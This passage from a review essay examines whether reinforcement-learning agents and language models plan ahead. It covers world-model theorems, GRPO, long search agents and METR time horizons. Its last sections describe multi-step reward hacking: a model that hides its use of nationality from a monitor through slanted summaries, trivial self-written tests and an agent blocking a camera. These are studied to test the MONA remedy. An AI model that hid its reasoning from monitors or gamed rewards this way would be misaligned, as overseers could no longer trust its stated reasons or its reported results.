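The variety of an agent's goals also matters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰ possible policies. If nothing is known about the environment beforehand, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides log₂ 5²⁰ ≈ 46 bits of information. A full model of the environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent with one goal needs to encode very little of its environment.

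The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at all goals up to a given depth, which is demanding. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Their procedure still recovered a model with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of imperfect policies must fall short on some sufficiently deep goal, so it does not require uniform competence. Instead, it tests one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. With n = 20, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the error bound is 0.04, compared with 0.17 from the original theorem. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but can't be used to discover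 how the world works. For transitions that fail the check, the agent's behaviour does not determine an accurate model.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban breaks this assumption, because no sequence of moves frees a box from a corner. The theorem therefore does not cover Sokoban, the game with the best evidence of planning.

### Recoverable from the policy or used by the agent?

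Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, a treasure hunter betting on the lock could store eleven answers in a table, one for each value of r from 0 to 10. An experimenter could read p off this table as easily as before, even though all the predicting happened when training filled in the table, and the hunter predicts nothing when it places a bet.

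The goals in the proof don't require much planning either. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent can move at random after the first choice. The goals have no deadline, so a random walk will eventually bring the agent back to the lock as often as necessary. The agent only has to calculate which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking longer.

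The best argument that a capable agent would use its model is that no network could store a separate answer for every possible goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent that handles them all has to work out its answers from something the goals share, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it, because it relies on only about n goals for each transition, and a network could easily store a table of answers for those.

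An intervention could distinguish an agent that uses an estimate of how often the lock opens from one that looks up its answers in a table. Changing the estimate should shift the first agent's choices on every task that involves the lock, while changing one table entry would alter only one answer. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this test in Sokoban. When they reversed the signal that marks a path as blocked, the network produced a route through a wall. This is direct evidence that the network uses what it has learned about obstacles, although the theorem doesn't apply to Sokoban.

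The extraction procedure can also miss a model that an agent uses. An agent may predict its surroundings well but still choose badly, for instance because it makes planning errors, and its choices would then reflect its model inaccurately. Probing the network's activations might still reveal the model.

### Tested conditions and conjectures

Ghugare and colleagues measured success rates and did not look for plans inside the IRU. Their experiments therefore test when extra computation raises success rates, which is easier to establish than when planning develops. Even so, repeated computation is the best supported of the proposed conditions, since it helped both the IRU and the DRC. Repetition with the same weights may not be necessary, since Bush's team found preliminary signs of plans forming across the layers of a ResNet.

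Experiments also support suitable structure as a condition for planning, but they don't point to one design. The DRC needed its grid-shaped memory in the tests by Guez and colleagues, whereas the IRU needed gates but no grid.

The evidence that varied tasks lead to planning is less direct. Variety can weaken a shortcut, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, and it makes tables of stored answers impractical. Neither effect guarantees planning, because training could produce a better heuristic instead. None of these studies varied the range of training tasks and then checked for plans inside the network.

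The importance of irreversible errors is still a conjecture. Guez and colleagues expected extra thinking time to matter most where wrong decisions are permanent, as they often are in Sokoban. But extra computation also helped in Lights Out, where pressing the same switch again undoes any move, and in boxpick, where the agent can pick a box back up. A more direct test would be to train the same architecture on ordinary Sokoban and on a version where the agent can also pull boxes, then compare how much each trained network gains from thinking steps and how clearly probes can read its plans.

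## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning plan ahead?

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers mathematics and programming problems. Its developers trained it to do this largely with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), by rewarding correct final answers. This training is model-free in the same sense as the DRC's.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including program output, records of games and people's accounts of what went wrong. A network that can predict the output of a command has something like a model of the computer. Pre-training also makes exploration easier, as videos of human players did in Minecraft, because the model can already solve some problems.

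A language model can also write its plan down. In Hanna and Corrado's terms, each word of reasoning is a thought action, because it changes only what the network reads next. Anyone can read such a plan without training a probe, but the plan may not guide what the model does.

### One reward for every word

GRPO does without the value function that PPO uses to estimate advantages. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards:

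Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | What the model wrote | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false start, a correction, the right answer | 1 | +1.73 |
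| 2 | The right method, with a slip in the last line | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | The wrong method | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | A rambling calculation with no answer | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes false starts in successful attempts more likely and sound methods in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems these errors should average out, because sound methods appear more often in successful attempts.

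With no discounting, the final reward is credited to the first token at full strength, but that credit is noisy. If one step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 50 attempts with the step and 50 without it before the expected difference in success rate is as large as its standard error. If the step raises the chance only to 51%, it takes about 5,000 of each. If all the attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

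### Longer tasks

These problems grow when a task takes dozens or hundreds of tool calls, such as searches, commands and file edits. Each call usually has less effect on the result, and an attempt may run out of space before it produces an answer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded with feedback on individual steps, for example from process reward models, which score intermediate work. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluation may miss errors introduced by training if both rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

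A language model agent is distinct from its harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. The same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness, so success on a long task does not show that the network did all the planning.

*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web. A search can miss the right page because of an alias or an unlucky keyword, so the model may have to rephrase its query many times. The trained model averaged 55 tool calls per attempt, and about one attempt in 20 used more than 97.

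The researchers gave the model a budget of 128,000 tokens per attempt. It could always see its earlier reasoning and tool calls, but only the five most recent tool results. They also added a bonus for searching. Before penalties for repetition and bad formatting, the reward was

R = 0.9y + 0.9y × min(0.005N, 0.15)

where y is a grade from 0 to 1 for the answer and N is the number of tool calls. A fully correct answer after 20 calls earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns nothing however long the agent searched. A mostly correct answer, with y = 0.75, earns at most 0.78, so extra searching cannot make up for a worse answer.

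Nong and colleagues tested the model on three sets of search questions and repeated the training without some of these changes. These are the results, in per cent:

| Version | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Attempts with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 87.6 |
| Full method | 59.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 99.9 |
| Budget of 64,000 tokens | 22.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 67.0 |
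| All tool results kept | 49.6 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |

With the smaller budget, many attempts reached the limit during training, and the model gradually shifted to short, incomplete searches. It performed far worse after training than before, though the smaller budget may also have limited it during the test.

Like GRPO, the method computes one advantage per attempt, here from groups of 16 attempts, and applies it to everything the model wrote over those 55 or so calls, so it does not identify which searches were useful. The improvements come from making long attempts more likely to end with an answer and keeping old search results out of the model's context.

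The model's written reasoning also served as its memory. Nong and colleagues found 55 attempts in which the deleted search results had contained evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the model had recorded that evidence in its reasoning before the deletion. It failed to do so in the other 11, all of which had more than 40 tool calls.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An AI agent may take much more or less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

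In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March, Cotra (2026) had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

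The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

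Models do less well on work that is hard to check automatically. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in their tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of how long a task models can complete with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

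An agent can complete a week-long software task without a week-long plan, because software gives constant feedback and the agent can write some code, run the tests and fix what fails. But the results show that an agent can make mistakes during a long attempt and still succeed. An agent that had to take 1,000 correct steps in a row, with no chance to repair an error, would need to get each one right 99.93% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. More plausibly, these agents make mistakes and recover from them.

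### Is step-by-step reasoning short-sighted?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that reasoning one step at a time differs from planning. In their model, a reasoning agent gives each available action a score û(s, a), such as how plausible it looks as the next step, and takes the highest-scoring action. If the score reflects only the present situation, the agent can make an early choice that rules out success much later.

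The first proof needs only a fork with two branches, with a large reward on the lower-scoring branch and nothing on the other. Beam search, which keeps several partial routes at once, fails in a similar way. If it keeps the B highest-scoring routes, B + 1 dead ends with higher scores can displace the only good route.

Looking ahead helps only if it reaches far enough. Suppose the agent can predict rewards over the next k steps. At each fork, both branches give no reward for k steps. On the next step, the good branch pays R and the decoy pays nothing, and then both lead to the next fork. The branches look equal within the agent's range, so it falls back on its score, which favours the decoy. Over H steps it loses at least

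R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a look-ahead of 3 steps and a task of 41, the agent misses ten rewards. The decoy carries no cost of its own.

In the proofs, the environment is chosen after the score is fixed, so they show that every score that ignores the future fails in some environment. They do not show that choosing one action at a time is short-sighted. A learned value function also scores actions one at a time, but its scores account for later rewards. A language model can also reason through several future steps before it commits to one action.

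Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores language models give to possible moves are short-sighted. The models answered questions by following links between facts in a database, and the part they searched always contained a valid route to the answer. Some first moves were traps that scored well immediately but led to worse regions. Their remedy, FLARE, simulates several routes, has a language model compare the complete routes, and uses the results to revise the value of the first move. It then takes only that move and plans again.

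| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error | Average accuracy on one question set, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The strategies performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. This is good evidence that early choices caused much of the difference in their performance.

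The main experiments are weaker evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1, because they used two LLaMA models and two versions of GPT-4o, none of which had comparable training in long reasoning. FLARE also has an advantage over model-free agents, because it can use the database to look up exactly where each move leads.

A smaller comparison in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, included reinforcement learning. A model prompted to alternate reasoning and action succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's external search. Wang and colleagues credit that policy with partial look-ahead. Training can evidently provide most of the benefit of search here, though the success rates don't show whether the trained policy looks ahead or has learned better habits.

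### What does a written plan prove?

A language model trained on many written plans can write a convincing one without using it to choose its actions. The text still meets the first of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, because it is a sequence of future actions, and it may seem to meet the second, evaluation, if it compares alternatives.

Researchers compared the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, with what they could decode from its activations. The model had to reach a goal in mazes presented as text, one move at a time. It made more mistakes when the maze was larger or had more walls, and when it was farther from the goal. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a familiar orientation.

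GPT-OSS-20B always solved mazes in which it had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of mazes, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward it. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training text. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected useless keys, but it had learned to value keys from rewards.

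A probe could decode a rough map of the maze from the model's activations. The map usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was less reliable about walls. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% would have been correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that the model often pursued the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the maze.

Some of that agreement could be due to chance. In an open maze with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer, so an inaccurate map can easily make a wrong move look right. The figure reached 88% in small and medium mazes with few walls, where such coincidences are most likely. Testing the same moves on randomly distorted maps would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

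The researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 40% of the time and all of the next four moves 13% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy rose to 54% for the next move but fell to 9% for the next four. Random guesses among four directions would score 25% and 0.4%. The longer plan may have become harder to decode because the model had written it down and could read it back. However, a probe that detected only the positions of the agent and the goal could also beat random guessing. The researchers describe their results as largely correlational, and unlike Bush's team in Sokoban, they did not alter the model's internal plan.

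Interventions give better evidence about stated reasoning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to review invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the rewritten version. In the training data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

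After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the tone of the model's rewritten version. The model described a Welsh teacher's gap between income and expenses favourably, but for an otherwise identical English teacher, whom the training data marked for rejection, it stressed how little money was left over. Performance fell sharply when the nationalities no longer matched the correct decisions.

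The model based its decision on the written text in this experiment, since it saw nothing else in the second step. But the text influenced the decision through its tone, so someone who read only the stated reasons would not have learned that nationality mattered. A plan or explanation can therefore affect what a model does without showing why.

### Early steps toward an unearned reward

The loan model had learned a multi-step reward hack, an unwanted strategy that earns a high reward only when two or more steps are combined. A slanted summary earns nothing unless the model later uses the slant to make its decision. Training can teach the two steps together even if the model does not plan the hack, because the reward for the decision also reinforces the summary that came before it.

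Farquhar and colleagues' remedy, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + v(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and v is the expected reward from then on. MONA replaces v with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

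r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long strategies, but only through steps that the overseer considers worthwhile at the time. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality no longer affected its results.

In a second test, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, often with the same answer each time, which poor code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests.

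The third test was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The agent could instead block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so this hack scored higher if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, among agents trained with PPO, ordinary training led to the hack in 91.5% of attempts, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

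In this grid, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which is much better guidance than an overseer can usually give. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to perform well. A range of steps still avoided the hack, but too many brought it back. In a small pilot, Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned judge. Its best calibrated version never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, so the low score may mostly reflect too little training.

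Approval must also be independent of results. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model learned to slant its summaries to influence that copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

MONA sacrifices some capability because an agent cannot easily learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and consider better monitoring a more suitable first response. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that returns the tests' expected answers.

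MONA removes the reward for learning a multi-step hack, but not a model's ability to carry one out. A language model may already have learned such strategies in pre-training, and it could still use them for reasons that did not come from MONA training.
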